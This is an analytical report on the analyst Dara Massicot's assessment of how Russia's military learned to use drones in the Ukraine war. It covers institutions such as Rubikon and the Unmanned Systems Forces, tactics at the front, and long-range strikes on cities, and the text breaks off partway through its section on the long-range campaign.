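# Dara Massicot on Russia's Wartime Adaptation to Drones in Ukraine

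## Who Dara Massicot is and what she says about Russian drones

Dara Massicot is an American analyst of the Russian armed forces and a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington. Since Russia began its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, she has studied how the Russian military fights, what it has lost and how it adapts. Drones matter a great deal to that work because both armies use them to find and hit targets, and Russia also launches them by the hundred at Ukrainian cities.

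Before joining Carnegie, Massicot was a senior analyst of Russian military capabilities at the US Department of Defense and then a senior policy researcher at RAND, a large American research organisation, according to her Carnegie Endowment profile, *Dara Massicot*. She has a master's degree from the US Naval War College and a bachelor's in Russian language and literature. Her Russian is useful because a good part of her argument rests on what Russian officers write for one another.

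She made that argument most fully in *How Russia Recovered*, published in the magazine Foreign Affairs in October 2025. She writes that Russia began in 2022 to collect its combat experience and spread the lessons through the armed forces, universities and arms makers. One result, she says, was that drones, once a Russian weakness, became a strength. She adds that the military studies its problems much better than it fixes them. She says Ukraine's lead in innovation is eroding, but does not say that Russia has overtaken Ukraine.

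### The kinds of drone

The smallest drones in the war are quadcopters, four-rotor machines that hover and send video back to an operator a few kilometres away. Both sides fly Chinese commercial models, such as DJI's, mainly to find trenches or parked vehicles and help gunners correct their fire. Russia also has fixed-wing reconnaissance drones, such as the Orlan and the Supercam, which fly farther and stay up longer. At the Helsinki Commission's US congressional briefing *Intercepting Terror* (2025), Major General Borys Kremenetskyi, Ukraine's defence attaché in Washington, said that Russia has at times fired Iskander ballistic missiles at Ukrainian troops after a drone found them gathered in one place. Soldiers call this kind of link between sensors, command and weapons a reconnaissance-strike complex.

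A first-person-view (FPV) drone is a small, cheap machine with a camera in its nose. The pilot watches the camera's video and usually steers the drone into a vehicle, a dugout or a single soldier, typically within ten or twenty kilometres. Most FPV drones depend on a radio link, so an enemy can bring them down by jamming the right frequencies. This is a form of electronic warfare, which means jamming or deceiving radio and navigation signals. Fibre-optic drones avoid radio jamming by sending video and commands through a thin cable that unspools behind them. A Canadian university paper, *Russian Drone Warfare Destruction Development Defence and Deterrence* (2025), credits Russia with using such drones first.

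Loitering munitions are larger and can fly tens of kilometres. They circle over an area until the operator finds a target, then dive on it. Russia's best-known type is the Lancet, which it uses against artillery and vehicles behind the front.

One-way attack drones cover the longest distances. The Iranian-designed Shahed-136 is a 3.5-metre aircraft of foam and plywood with a warhead of 40 to 50 kilograms, according to Newswav's *The US is using repurposed Iranian drone technology to attack Iran*. It flies at about 185 kilometres an hour to targets more than 1,600 kilometres away. The basic version follows a route programmed before launch and checks its position by satellite, so it suits fixed targets such as power stations but is vulnerable to false navigation signals. Russia builds its own versions under the name Geran. In a joint interview with Massicot, *What We Know About Drone Use in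 the Iran War* (Feldstein and Massicot, 2026), her Carnegie colleague Steve Feldstein attributes the appeal to price, saying that the American drone derived from the Shahed costs about $35,000, compared with roughly $2.5 million for a new Tomahawk cruise missile.

Writers do not always use these labels consistently. Massicot has grouped the Lancet with FPV drones in one place and listed loitering munitions separately in another, and some authors call the Shahed a loitering munition because it can circle before it dives. In practice, the differences that matter are how far a drone flies and whether someone is watching through its camera at the end of its flight.

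### What her evidence is

Massicot gives her fullest account of her sources in *Russian Military Reconstitution* (2024), a Carnegie study of how Russia might rebuild its forces by 2030. She drew on Russian news media (including opposition outlets), officials' speeches, military science journals and service newspapers, along with Ukrainian and Western analysis. She also used commercial satellite images to find where Russia restores damaged units and to check how fast old equipment was leaving the storage bases.

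She is frank about the weaknesses of this material. People who release information about the war often want to influence readers as well as inform them. Russia has classified more and more military subjects, and many of its primary sources have become scarcer and less reliable. It tightened the law on public discussion of the military in 2021, and journal writers now tend to comment on Ukraine by writing about Afghanistan or the Second World War, so outsiders have to judge which remarks are really about the present. For these reasons, she set out the possible courses of Russian rebuilding without naming the most likely one.

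Such sources are most credible when they contain an embarrassing admission. One example in Massicot's 2025 essay comes from Military Thought, which she describes as the Russian military's flagship publication. It attributed 60 to 70 percent of Russia's electronic-warfare failures between 2022 and 2024 to equipment malfunctions and the rest to Ukrainian fire. Officers have little reason to invent such a figure. A minister's production target or a claim that a new training course has worked deserves less trust. Even an honest journal article shows only what staff officers and researchers recommend, not whether drone crews at the front have changed anything. Massicot makes this gap between recommendations and practice a main part of her argument.

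False reporting makes this worse. In an August 2026 interview, *Is the Russia-Ukraine War Vibe Shift Real?* (Massicot, Miller and Weiss, 2026), Massicot described how Russian commanders misstate their positions to their superiors, so that troops appear 4 kilometres from a fortified city on one map and 15 kilometres away on another. If headquarters cannot trust reports about where its soldiers are, its studies of how they fought may be wrong too. She had already warned in 2024 that false reporting could impede the military's learning after the war.

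Satellite images are more useful for counting tanks than drones. Tanks stand in open yards where an analyst can count them over several months, while workers assemble small drones indoors and soldiers carry them in boxes. So the drone production numbers in the 2024 study are goals and plans, not counts of finished drones.

Massicot's visits to Ukraine let her check her analysis against the accounts of people defending against Russian attacks. She told the Helsinki Commission in July 2025 that she had met Ukrainian air-defence teams and seen their operators at work. These teams know at first hand when an attack follows a new pattern, but they cannot see the Russian planning behind it and have an obvious interest in getting more Western interceptors. Massicot said at the same briefing that she had no access to Russia's strike plans and was drawing her conclusions from what Russia hit. She could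 not repeat some of what she had heard, including the details of a technical problem that Ukrainian and American specialists had solved together.

The Russia Strategic Initiative, a US Defense Department organisation, sponsored the 2024 study. The economist Richard Connolly wrote the chapter on finance, so the budget forecasts are his. The study has more than 200 notes, but the Foreign Affairs essay has none, so readers can't trace many of its figures to a Russian document and have to take Massicot's word for them.

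### How her view developed

At the start of 2024, Massicot was writing about Ukraine's shortages. *Hold, Build, and Strike* (Kofman, Lee and Massicot, 2024), an article for the website War on the Rocks, reported that howitzers near the city of Bakhmut were receiving only smoke shells. It called Ukraine's 2023 offensive a missed opportunity and proposed a strategy for recovering the advantage. Because the article is about Ukrainian strategy and Massicot wrote it with Michael Kofman and Rob Lee, both well-known analysts of the war, it gives little evidence of what she alone thought of Russian drones.

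Many specialists were then cautious about how much drones had changed the war. *Evolution Not Revolution*, published in February 2024 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, described most of the drones as small, piloted by people and not broadly networked, with only local effects. Neither side had gained a decisive edge from them, in part because each kept countering the other's innovations.

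The Carnegie study came out that September. Its main finding on industry was that Russia's capacity to produce equipment, except drones, had levelled off by early 2024. Massicot attributes the plateau to the state of the factories. The plants that build new tanks and armoured vehicles also repair damaged ones, and Western think tanks estimated that about three quarters of the equipment reaching the front was refurbished. To produce much more, Russia would have had to build new plants or stop existing lines to retool them, and it could not spare those lines during the war.

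Russia built a new factory at Alabuga, in Tatarstan, with a goal of making 6,000 to 10,000 Geran-2 drones a year. Some civilian factories, including bakeries, also switched to making drones. Labour was short across the country, and the polytechnic college beside the Alabuga plant put its students to work on drones, including some recruited from Africa and Central Asia. Defence-industry leaders wanted to make 32,000 unmanned aircraft a year by 2030 and raise the domestic share to 70 percent. The government had reportedly set aside 713 billion roubles, about $8 billion, for this.

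Ukrainian figures from the following summer support the exception. Kremenetskyi told the Helsinki Commission on 24 July 2025 that Russia had already launched 5,635 long-range drones that month, about 60 percent of them attack drones and the rest decoys. That is about 3,400 attack drones in just over three weeks, or a third of the upper goal Alabuga had set for a year. Launches are an imperfect measure of output because Russia saves up drones for large raids and makes similar types elsewhere, but it could not have launched this many if production had stayed at its early-2024 level.

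In the 2024 study, Massicot was much less confident about innovation. She found plenty of ideas but too little money to develop them. Investment in Russian military start-ups had fallen by 56 percent in a year, and small firms struggled to win contracts from the big state companies. Patent officials could not keep up with proposals for defences against drones, and a commander could reward a soldier's invention with at most 800 roubles, about $9. The army had created new posts for drone and FPV operators, but she expected it to need more schools and instructors to fill them. She suggested that it might hire veterans discharged for injuries.

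A year later she judged several of these matters differently. In 2024 she wrote that Russia had not yet set up a comprehensive centre for lessons learned, and that wartime changes would probably stay short-term and technical until the fighting stopped. Her 2025 essay describes a complex learning system that Russia had quietly built by early 2023, well before the earlier study appeared. It also says that the start-ups were selling to the military, with help from the defence minister, Andrey Belousov. The two accounts do not directly contradict each other. In 2024 she already saw units passing lessons along the front and up to the General Staff, and the system she described in 2025 is a network of commissions, conferences and research staffs rather than a single centre. But the later judgement is much stronger. Part of the difference must come from what she learned in the meantime about events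 that had already happened, which is a reason to be careful with any account of such a secretive institution, including her latest.

At the Helsinki Commission briefing, held between the two publications, Massicot called the evolution of drone warfare on both sides the most dramatic change in warfare of the previous three years. This was a much stronger claim than the CNAS assessment of early 2024. Between that assessment and the briefing, fibre-optic drones had spread and the raids on cities had grown several times larger.

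Since the essay, she has developed her views mostly in conversation. War on the Rocks' list of her contributions shows two more discussions with Kofman and the host, Ryan Evans, before the end of 2025. In her March 2026 interview with Feldstein, she said that Iran's mass launches of Shaheds at American bases and Gulf states resembled Russian practice, and that this was probably the result of shared learning.

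The published summary of a July 2026 podcast, *How Ukraine Put Russia on the Backfoot* (Kofman, Massicot and Evans, 2026), credits Ukraine's growing use of drones at all ranges with changing the war's momentum, and leaves open whether Russia was adapting. In August, after another visit to Ukraine, Massicot was more guarded. She would not call the war as a whole a stalemate, but thought the word fitted armoured manoeuvre, because drones had made it nearly impossible for either army to use tanks. She said the zone in which drones make movement so dangerous was 20 to 30 kilometres deep and expanding. Her earlier figures were 30 kilometres on either side of the front in July 2025, then ten miles, or 16 kilometres, in the October essay. These figures are best taken as an experienced observer's estimates of a danger that decreases with distance, and they are too rough to show how fast the zone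 has grown.

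## How Russia turns battlefield experience into drone units and weapons

Massicot judges the Russian military against five steps that she says the armed forces that learn best follow: acquiring combat experience, analysing it, proposing recommendations, spreading these through the force and implementing them. In her 2025 essay, she finds Russia weak mainly at implementation.

### From soldiers' advice to official manuals

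Russian soldiers began sharing advice before Moscow organised it. They used social networks and closed online channels, and some wrote and published their own manuals. Massicot considers this an important but unreliable first stage of wartime learning. Unless the wider organisation records a lesson, it tends to disappear over time or never reach the units that need it.

In 2022 the military ordered staff officers and researchers to command posts near the front. They studied battle results, read commanders' logs, interviewed personnel and wrote analytical reports. After further review, the military sent these reports to its wartime headquarters in Rostov, the General Staff, the service headquarters, the academies, arms makers and military researchers. More than 20 commissions in Moscow are now working to implement the recommendations.

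The Russian military passes these lessons to its troops through bulletins, workshops and conferences. The Southern Military District repeatedly brings together people from the ground forces, the air force, electronic-warfare units and industry, and teaches them how to detect, suppress and destroy Ukrainian drones. At a 2023 conference at Russia's artillery academy, soldiers and specialists revised artillery tactics and worked out how to integrate drones into artillery strikes.

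Russia also made more than 450 interim changes to its combat manuals in three years, and military leaders expect to rewrite the manuals completely after the war. Massicot does not say how many of these changes concern drones or how large they are, so the figure is better evidence that Russia is revising its manuals than that the revisions have worked.

The military also uses these lessons in training. It rotates troops between the front and the training ranges, and holds secure video meetings between units and academies when nobody can travel. Some disabled veterans now teach full time, as Massicot suggested in 2024 they might. Instructors teach soldiers to drive through areas full of drones, and film exercises from the air to review a unit's mistakes. New lieutenants get two extra months of instruction, part of it on using drones.

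Massicot's essay does not follow any single drone lesson through all these steps, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute, an American think tank, describes a good example in *Russia's Drone Line Experiment* (2026). In the summer of 2025 Russia's 2nd Combined Arms Army, which was responsible for 32 kilometres of front, reorganised its attack-drone crews. It divided the ground beyond the Ukrainian front positions into two belts and 18 sectors, instead of letting each regiment or brigade concentrate on its own area. The plan assigned 165 people to the first belt, which was 5 kilometres deep and called the "total clearance zone". In the second, from 5 to 10 kilometres, 293 people, most of them from special forces, reconnaissance and artillery units, were to attack supply routes with an allowance of 560 drones a day. Detachments of Rubikon, the defence ministry's drone centre, were responsible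 for targets farther back.

By the end of the summer, the whole Centre Group of Forces, one of six groupings along the front, was using the scheme. The group began with 60 sectors in the two nearer belts and 22 beyond them, then cut these to 54 and 12 in the autumn. Armies in the western and southern groupings tried their own versions. The 6th Combined Arms Army, for instance, assigned up to 60 crews to a zone reaching 25 kilometres beyond the front and another eight to the next 10 kilometres. Ukrainian units facing these forces said the system worked.

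The Foreign Policy Research Institute also reports that the Russian military keeps statistics on how well each type of drone performs and bases recommendations on them. This supports Massicot's account of an organisation that studies its experience and circulates the results. In this case, the method spread from one army to a whole grouping within a few months. The Russians were partly responding to a Ukrainian programme, also called Drone Line, which reinforced frontline brigades with five specialised drone regiments and brigades. By the autumn the Centre grouping had about 1,700 drone crews, the densest concentration on the Russian side of the front, but it did not achieve a breakthrough.

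### Factories, start-ups and foreign parts

Commanders can order a change in tactics, but better equipment has to be manufactured, which took years under the normal state system. Aleksei Chadaev, who is behind the Russian drone maker Ushkuynik, said in 2024 that a new weapon needed two years of research and two of design before testing and acceptance, so the shortest cycle was six to eight years. Weapons in Ukraine needed updating every three months. Samuel Bendett, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses, quotes him in a chapter of *The Future Russian Way of War* (Muzyka, Bendett and Golts, 2025).

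Massicot describes several attempts to shorten this process. The defence ministry relaxed its rules on research and development, and held meetings to make sure that manufacturers received and acted on feedback from frontline units. Companies sent specialists into occupied Ukraine to repair equipment, study its performance and report back, as they had done during Russia's intervention in Syria. From early 2023 the Kremlin also brought civilian universities and research centres into defence work. Military and civilian engineers now work more closely to test prototypes before sending them into combat.

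Belousov had led state projects to support drone production before he became defence minister in May 2024. According to Massicot, he helped the start-ups by connecting them to the state-owned companies that dominate the arms industry. Bendett's chapter gives two examples. In June 2025 the arms maker Kalashnikov agreed to set up a joint venture with Ushkuynik, which assembles fibre-optic drones. In August Kalashnikov agreed to take drones selected by Project Archangel, a volunteer group that trains operators, and eventually mass-produce them. The company wanted a shorter path from development to use at the front. Small firms also need partners because, as Chadaev admits, they cannot quickly mass-produce products such as drone ammunition.

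Russian engineers can learn from the front what to build, but they depend partly on foreign suppliers to build it in quantity. Massicot told the Helsinki Commission briefing that, besides the Iranian technology behind the Geran, Russia was getting Chinese components and machine tools, which helped particularly with fibre-optic drones and with raising output. John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, on the same panel, said that Russia had expanded its production of missiles and Shahed-type drones largely thanks to China. Many of the FPV drones that Bendett describes are made almost entirely of Chinese parts that Russians bought on commercial marketplaces.

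### What volunteers contribute

The Russian army entered the war short of small drones, and civilians supplied much of what it lacked. Mariya Omelicheva, a professor at the US National Defense University, gives examples in a January 2026 memo for the academic network PONARS Eurasia. Volunteers in Tula made an FPV drone called the Ovod, and online donors paid for its design, testing and mass production. In August and September 2024, one Telegram channel raised 30 million roubles, about $374,000, to buy quadcopters for a naval infantry brigade and an air assault regiment.

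In *Russian Efforts to Centralize Drone Units May Degrade Russian Drone Operations*, a study for the Institute for the Study of War, Stepanenko (2024) writes that drone detachments formed informally inside ordinary units and got most of their training from volunteer organisations. Many operators were officially still infantrymen, medics or signallers, and their commanders could order them back to those jobs.

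Belousov acknowledged in December 2024 how much the ministry needed this help. He said its normal procedures made it "extremely difficult" to get technical solutions to the troops quickly, so volunteers and donors were involved in important developments such as FPV drones. By his count, the military had received more than 65 projects since April from what Russians call the "people's military-industrial complex", including 31 types of drone. His admission about the procedures is more credible than these totals.

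Massicot's essay gives these civilians much less space than the ministry's researchers, commissions and factories. She mentions soldiers' informal advice and the start-ups, but says little about donors or volunteer workshops. *Beyond Lessons Learned*, a paper from the Egmont Institute, a Belgian think tank, gives volunteers, veterans, private developers and military bloggers a central role alongside the ministry's researchers. It calls this hybrid learning system Russia's most important military innovation since 2022, and argues that these groups shorten the time between combat experience and institutional change.

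For small drones, Belousov's admission favours the Egmont version. Bloggers can also bring Moscow bad news that officers hide. Omelicheva describes how bloggers accused subordinates of General Gennady Anashkin of sending in false reports of progress near Siversk. Anashkin then lost his post as acting commander of the Southern Military District. Massicot's studies of false reporting show why such an outside source might be useful.

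But Bendett describes weaknesses among the volunteers that explain why the ministry still matters. The quality of donated equipment varies, and what a unit receives often depends on whether its commander knows the right organisation. Volunteers do not always understand what the military needs, and soldiers sometimes unknowingly ask for outdated systems. Chadaev complains that inventors refuse to share their designs because they fear theft. Donors and their families are also growing tired after years of fundraising. Omelicheva adds that separate groups duplicate one another's research.

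A workshop can develop a good drone quickly, but it has no authority to equip every brigade with it or decide how crews train. The volunteer-funded "Judgement Day" project, a forerunner of Rubikon, ran into this limit. It was important in developing unmanned systems, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Inside Rubicon* (2026), but its experience and inventions did not spread evenly through the military.

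### Rubikon

Belousov established Rubikon on 2 August 2024 to combine research, procurement, training and combat use of unmanned systems in one organisation. It covers ground vehicles and boats as well as aircraft. Its members earn about as much as Russia's special operations troops, far more than ordinary soldiers. At first, it could select its people carefully and take whole drone teams from other units. Most of the detail about Rubikon comes from *Inside Rubicon*. Militarnyi's *Rapid Expansion Brings Systemic Problems to Russia's Rubikon Center*, a Ukrainian news report on the study, names the study's authors as Dmytro Putiata, a Ukrainian marine, and Rob Lee, one of Massicot's co-authors in 2024.

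The Rubikon centre has a headquarters, research and training departments, analysts and combat detachments. Each detachment tests new equipment and tactics at the front. It gets drones directly from manufacturers and tells them directly what works, so it can get a design changed faster than an ordinary brigade can. Stepanenko reports that the analysts compile information on how Russian forces use drones, study the footage and propose improvements. Rubikon passes on what it learns by training instructors, and by teaching crews from ordinary units in the occupied areas.

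This fits Massicot's brief description of Rubikon as an elite unit whose experiments now shape how other drone units are taught. Neither she nor the *Inside Rubicon* study gives the number of ordinary crews that have had this training or compares their results before and after it. There is better evidence of what Rubikon's own detachments have achieved. They helped Russia retake the Ukrainian-held part of its Kursk region in early 2025 by disrupting Ukrainian supplies, and Ukrainian brigades near Kostiantynivka later attributed some Russian advances to them.

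Rubikon then grew quickly. In April 2025 it had eight detachments, and the six assigned to the groups of forces each had a planned strength of 149 people. By June 2026 it had 17 detachments, two battalions and six companies, and the standard detachment had grown to 474 people. This larger detachment has its own FPV, reconnaissance and counter-drone teams, so it can work more independently. The centre as a whole grew from about 1,450 people in March 2025 to about 5,000 a year later, and it has authority to reach 9,000. About 700 people work in training and support, and 270 work in the departments, which include research.

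Stepanenko warned in December 2024 that the ministry's campaign to bring drone operators and developers under central control could weaken drone operations and slow innovation. Her article describes two well-known operators, officially listed as snipers, who died that September after a commander dissolved their informal detachment and sent them into a frontal assault, reportedly as punishment for criticising their superiors. Rubikon's performance in 2025 counts against her general forecast, but her Russian sources were right that new drone organisations would take specialists from existing units.

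### The Unmanned Systems Forces

In November 2025, a month after Massicot's essay appeared, Russia set up its Unmanned Systems Forces as a separate branch of the military. Ukraine had created a branch of the same name in 2024. According to the Estonian Foreign Intelligence Service's *Russia is adapting its armed forces for unmanned warfare*, Russia wanted to centralise control, absorb the many improvised drone units and introduce standard tactics across the armed forces. If the reorganisation works, crews should depend less on which volunteers trained them.

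A headquarters for the new forces had existed since March 2025, according to Parfonov (2026) in *Russia's Unmanned Systems Forces Become Wildcard in Moscow's Military Modernization*. It collects requests for drones and plans purchases and repairs, while a separate ministry directorate signs the contracts and manages development. Rubikon belongs to this directorate, so the same part of the ministry tests drones at the front and buys them. Below the headquarters, each level of command from armies down to regiments has a drone staff.

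Parfonov takes much of the expansion plan from a 2026 article in Military Thought, a journal Massicot also uses. The article reviews Russian and foreign drone units in light of the war and proposes a new structure in four phases, ending with nearly 210,000 people in 977 units of all sizes. It is unclear how many of these units will be battalions. Parfonov gives 150 in one place and at least 204 in another, while the Estonian service expects about 190.

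The Foreign Policy Research Institute estimates that the drone branch had about 87,000 people at the end of 2025, with a target of 165,000 a year later. Robert Brovdi, who commands Ukraine's Unmanned Systems Forces, gives a similar starting figure and says that the branch had reached 114,000 by 1 May 2026, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russia 'ripping off' Ukraine's drone forces success, Unmanned Systems Forces commander says* (2026). That is growth of about 7,000 people a month, slightly more than the 6,500 needed to reach the target. Yet the Foreign Policy Research Institute also reports that Russia is missing its monthly recruitment quotas. Transfers from other parts of the military could explain how the branch is growing despite this, but they would weaken the units that lose people.

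Russia is looking for more recruits outside the army. Thirty-two universities teach drone operation, and recruiters seek civilian pilots, model-aircraft enthusiasts and competitive video-game players. The government's civilian drone programme aims to train a million specialists and offer drone lessons in three quarters of schools by 2030. *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, a study by the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that federal, regional and industrial strategies prioritise drones and artificial intelligence, usually describing them in civilian or dual-use terms. However, Parfonov reports that the 2025–2026 budget does not include the 77.7 billion roubles (about $900 million) needed for the second phase of the branch's expansion.

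### Where the process breaks

Training is one example of the gap Massicot describes between recommendations and practice. Volunteers bound for Ukraine now learn the right skills, fighting in small assault teams under constant threat from drones, but their course is too short and they arrive unprepared. Conscript training has only partly changed. Russian officials report that some district training centres teach outdated material, and the military has resorted to snap inspections to check whether instructors follow the new directives.

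Aleksandr Golts, in his chapter of *The Future Russian Way of War*, says basic training lasts two to three weeks. He also doubts that Russia can integrate drone troops properly, because conditions change faster than orders from above and officers fear punishment for departing from those orders. Massicot is somewhat more hopeful. She reports that some junior officers now receive an objective and must plan how to achieve it themselves, which she considers a major shift for such a centralised military.

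Quality control is Massicot's clearest example of a recommendation that Russia has not followed. A snap inspection of hundreds of electronic-warfare systems, a main defence against drones, found defects in 30 percent, most often because of poor electronic parts. Officials recommended an overhaul of the whole quality-control system. Manufacturers are correcting defects in the equipment, but Russia has not carried out the overhaul.

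The Egmont Institute finds a failure higher up, at the political level, where the system cannot correct its strategy. Massicot's essay describes a case that fits this finding. Russian commanders know that drones make large armoured assaults nearly impossible, so they have turned to small assault groups. These groups suffer extremely high casualties and cannot seize and hold ground as a large force can, but the Kremlin insists on continuing the offensive.

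Massicot's examples give little detail on implementation inside the drone units, a gap the 2026 studies partly fill. Even in the Centre grouping, the new Drone Line method did not cover the drone units of an army corps and several naval infantry formations fighting in the grouping's area. The Foreign Policy Research Institute sees Rubikon partly as compensation for the slow adaptation of ordinary forces, and argues that these forces need to solve their own problems more systematically.

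Rubikon's expansion makes that harder. It has lowered its entry standards, and it takes some of its new crews from regiments and brigades that need them for reconnaissance and fire support. Ukraine weakened its own frontline brigades in the same way, at least temporarily, when it expanded its Drone Line units. Rubikon also competes for skilled people with Russia's 50th Unmanned Systems Brigade, which aims to grow from 1,300 to 7,000 personnel. Rubikon's former commander now leads that brigade, and about 600 of his people moved there with him. Officials have tried several times to reshape Rubikon. Some of these attempts would have reduced or removed its research and development centre, leaving it less able to run the experiments that other units are supposed to learn from.

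## How Russia uses drones at the front and against cities

### Finding and hitting targets

By June 2022 Russian artillery was killing up to 100 Ukrainian soldiers a day, mainly because it fired so many shells. Its reaction times varied. After a drone spotted one Ukrainian battery, Russian gunners hit it while it was still getting into position, but other Ukrainian soldiers remembered a lag of almost three hours between detection and the first shells. *The Evolution of Russia's Precision Strike*, a study by Kaushal and Cranny-Evans (2026) for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI) in London, describes how Russia then came to rely much more on large numbers of cheap, precise weapons.

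By the second year of the war, the Russian army had put several drones directly under commanders who could order artillery fire. *Meatgrinder*, an earlier RUSI study by Watling and Reynolds, identifies the Strelets command and communications system as the key to this coordination. It also finds that Russian gunners were relying more on 120-millimetre mortars and less on heavy howitzers because ammunition and barrels were short.

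Ukraine's American HIMARS rocket launchers forced Russia to disperse its ammunition stores, and Ukraine's new Western howitzers were more accurate than Russian ones. Russia had its own precision shell, the Krasnopol, which homes in on a laser spot that a drone or soldier shines on the target. But its range is only 25 kilometres, so Russian crews had to bring their guns dangerously close to the front to use it.

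Russian forces use the Lancet, an exploding drone, to attack Ukrainian guns. Early versions could fly up to 40 kilometres. Typically, a Z-16 reconnaissance drone, which can stay up for four hours, finds the target and relays the Lancet's radio signal. The Lancet can fly for only about 40 minutes, so the Z-16 keeps watch until it arrives. The Lancet's pilot steers by live video from its nose and, according to Forces News, delivers a 3-kilogram warhead. The Z-16's operator watches the result and orders another strike if the first fails.

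By 2024 Russian units routinely combined these weapons. They shelled a Ukrainian artillery position to suppress the guns and nearby troops, then launched one loitering munition after another until one hit. If all missed, an Orlan-30 drone could mark the target for a Krasnopol shell. Ukrainian gunners responded by keeping each gun in a covered shelter behind layers of netting and moving it to one of several other positions to fire. Crews often left the gun as soon as they finished firing.

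LostArmour, a pro-Russian website, recorded 777 Lancet strikes in 2023 and just over 1,800 in 2024, when about 1,300 were against artillery. A recorded strike does not necessarily mean a destroyed gun. Ukrainska Pravda's *A scalpel against air defences* (2026) puts the Russian trackers' total since summer 2022 at around 4,000. If the counts are comparable, Lancet strikes fell from about 150 a month in 2024 to fewer than 90 a month afterwards. But Russia has kept improving the weapon. Militarnyi reports that the 2025 version has a longer range and a stronger warhead, but that Ukrainian forces still shoot it down.

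It is less clear that Lancets reduced Russia's need for shells. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans compared Lancet strikes with shelling in three sectors over about 130 weeks. Weeks with more Lancet strikes tended to have somewhat less shelling, with correlations of about −0.3, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship. But they did not find statistically significant evidence that the changes in Lancet strikes came before the changes in shelling. Russia was also buying more shells and firing 45,000 rounds a day in the summer of 2024, so the Lancet was at most a partial substitute.

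Massicot herself has said little about the Lancet. In her 2024 study, she reports that Russian military experts and leaders considered it proven in combat and wanted it mass-produced as soon as possible. At the Helsinki Commission briefing in July 2025, she spoke only of loitering munitions in general.

Russia now uses FPV drones more than artillery against people and unarmoured vehicles. One Ukrainian unit lost 80 percent of its soldiers in four days in 2024 without seeing the Russians. A survivor said the Russians sent FPV drones first, then used mortars and artillery if the drones failed to get through. Near Pokrovsk, Russia brought in hundreds of operators whose drones used a radio frequency that Ukrainian jammers did not cover. Several villages fell before the defenders adapted.

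Even so, FPV drones often fail. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans cite Jakub Jajcay, who fought on the Ukrainian side and reported that 43 percent of missions hit something, about 31 percent failed because of jamming, and another 10 percent failed because the warhead did not explode. They contrast these figures with the 99 percent reliability expected of an American artillery shell, but that figure measures whether a shell works, not whether it hits the target. Jajcay's figures also probably describe Ukrainian drones better than Russian ones. Jamming caused more than half of the failures, which shows why a fibre-optic cable is so useful.

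At the Helsinki Commission briefing, Massicot called the rise of Russian fibre-optic drones since 2024 a particular challenge, but added that Ukraine was catching up quickly. The price of fibre-optic cable has since risen sharply, and the Kyiv Independent reports that this is affecting Russian FPV operations.

Russia also uses drones alongside much heavier glide bombs. Massicot told the briefing that the Russian air force's main task was now to release these bombs from 30 to 70 kilometres away, because its commanders feared losing aircraft to Ukrainian air defences. The bombs steer mainly by satellite, so they suit buildings and fixed defensive positions better than moving vehicles. Kaushal and Cranny-Evans count more than 40,000 dropped in 2024. A Ukrainian platoon in a fortified house may therefore face a bomb if it stays inside and an FPV drone if it leaves. Russian crews, including Rubikon's,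 also attack Ukrainian drone operators, probably locating them by their antenna signals.

### How far the danger reaches

In July 2025, Massicot judged that most movement within 30 kilometres of the front had become very difficult. Her October essay gives a distance of ten miles (16 kilometres), but the two figures are compatible because they describe different things. The July figure covers both armies and includes weapons that fly farther than most FPV drones. The October figure describes the approach that Ukrainian troops have to cross, which is well within FPV range and which she expected to become even more dangerous. The belts that the 2nd Combined Arms Army drew up in 2025 are divided in a similar way.

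Within this zone, drone crews attack single soldiers as well as vehicles. Kremenetskyi, the Ukrainian defence attaché, told the briefing that trenches no longer hid soldiers and that their best protection was to move fast. Russian drones also attack the ground robots sent in place of soldiers. The Conflict Intelligence Team (2026), a group that tracks the war through open sources, reported in March that these robots had become priority targets.

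Expensive equipment is at risk even farther back. Massicot said Russian reconnaissance had improved enough over two or three years to find Patriot air-defence batteries that deployed too far forward and stayed in one place too long. Russia often uses Iskander missiles to attack these batteries.

### Why Russia attacks in small groups

Ukrainian drones can find Russian armoured forces as they assemble for an assault. Massicot quotes Russian strategists who admit in military journals that their traditional formations have ceased "to serve as the main condition for achieving success". Russia has added drone, assault and reconnaissance detachments to help its small assault teams get through prepared defences. The teams sometimes break into these defences, but they still cannot hold ground as a large force can.

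Kaushal and Cranny-Evans help explain why a break-in seldom leads to larger gains. Russia is getting better at briefly suppressing the defenders, but it lacks skilled, highly mobile troops to push through the gap. Ukrainian drones can still attack whoever follows the first group, which makes it hard to bring up reinforcements and supplies. Around Kupyansk, Russian soldiers who infiltrated Ukrainian lines often ended up surrounded.

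Drones are only part of the reason for this way of fighting. The airpower specialist Justin Bronk points out in Foreign Affairs that both armies lost much of their armour and many of their elite units early in the war, and that neither has won control of the air. Since mid-2023 neither has managed a large-scale manoeuvre combining tanks, infantry and artillery, and infantry have had to probe through minefields against fixed defences. He argues that short-range drones proved so effective partly because these conditions already existed. This qualifies Massicot's explanation, because an army with more armour, better mine clearance and control of the air might manoeuvre more freely against the same drones.

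Russia still launches some armoured attacks. The Conflict Intelligence Team described a large mechanised assault near Lyman in March 2026, in which Ukrainian drones reportedly destroyed 54 vehicles, including two tanks and seven infantry fighting vehicles. Elsewhere that week, Russian troops attacked with motorcycles and a few light armoured carriers. The reported losses near Lyman support Massicot's view of what happens when Russia masses vehicles, but the assault also shows that some commanders still think it worth trying.

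Russian losses have risen partly because drones make it so hard to rescue the wounded. GZERO Media's *The tide is turning in the Russia-Ukraine war* attributes most Russian casualties to drones and says that by March 2026 nearly two Russian soldiers were dying for every one wounded. Its totals for the whole war, more than 350,000 dead among over a million killed and seriously wounded, suggest roughly two seriously wounded for each death. If both estimates are right, wounded soldiers have become far less likely to survive. Massicot also says that neighbouring Russian units lose more people than necessary when they move or relieve one another because they fail to coordinate, a problem that has little to do with technology.

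### The long-range campaign

Russia attacks cities mainly by sending more weapons at once than the defenders can handle. Massicot told the Helsinki Commission that Russia could now launch missiles from aircraft, ships and the ground in several places and have them arrive within minutes of one another, which it could not do in 2022. A salvo might contain 30 missiles or, more rarely, 150 to 200. Some missiles circle a city for hours or double back before striking, and some release chaff or flares to confuse the defences.

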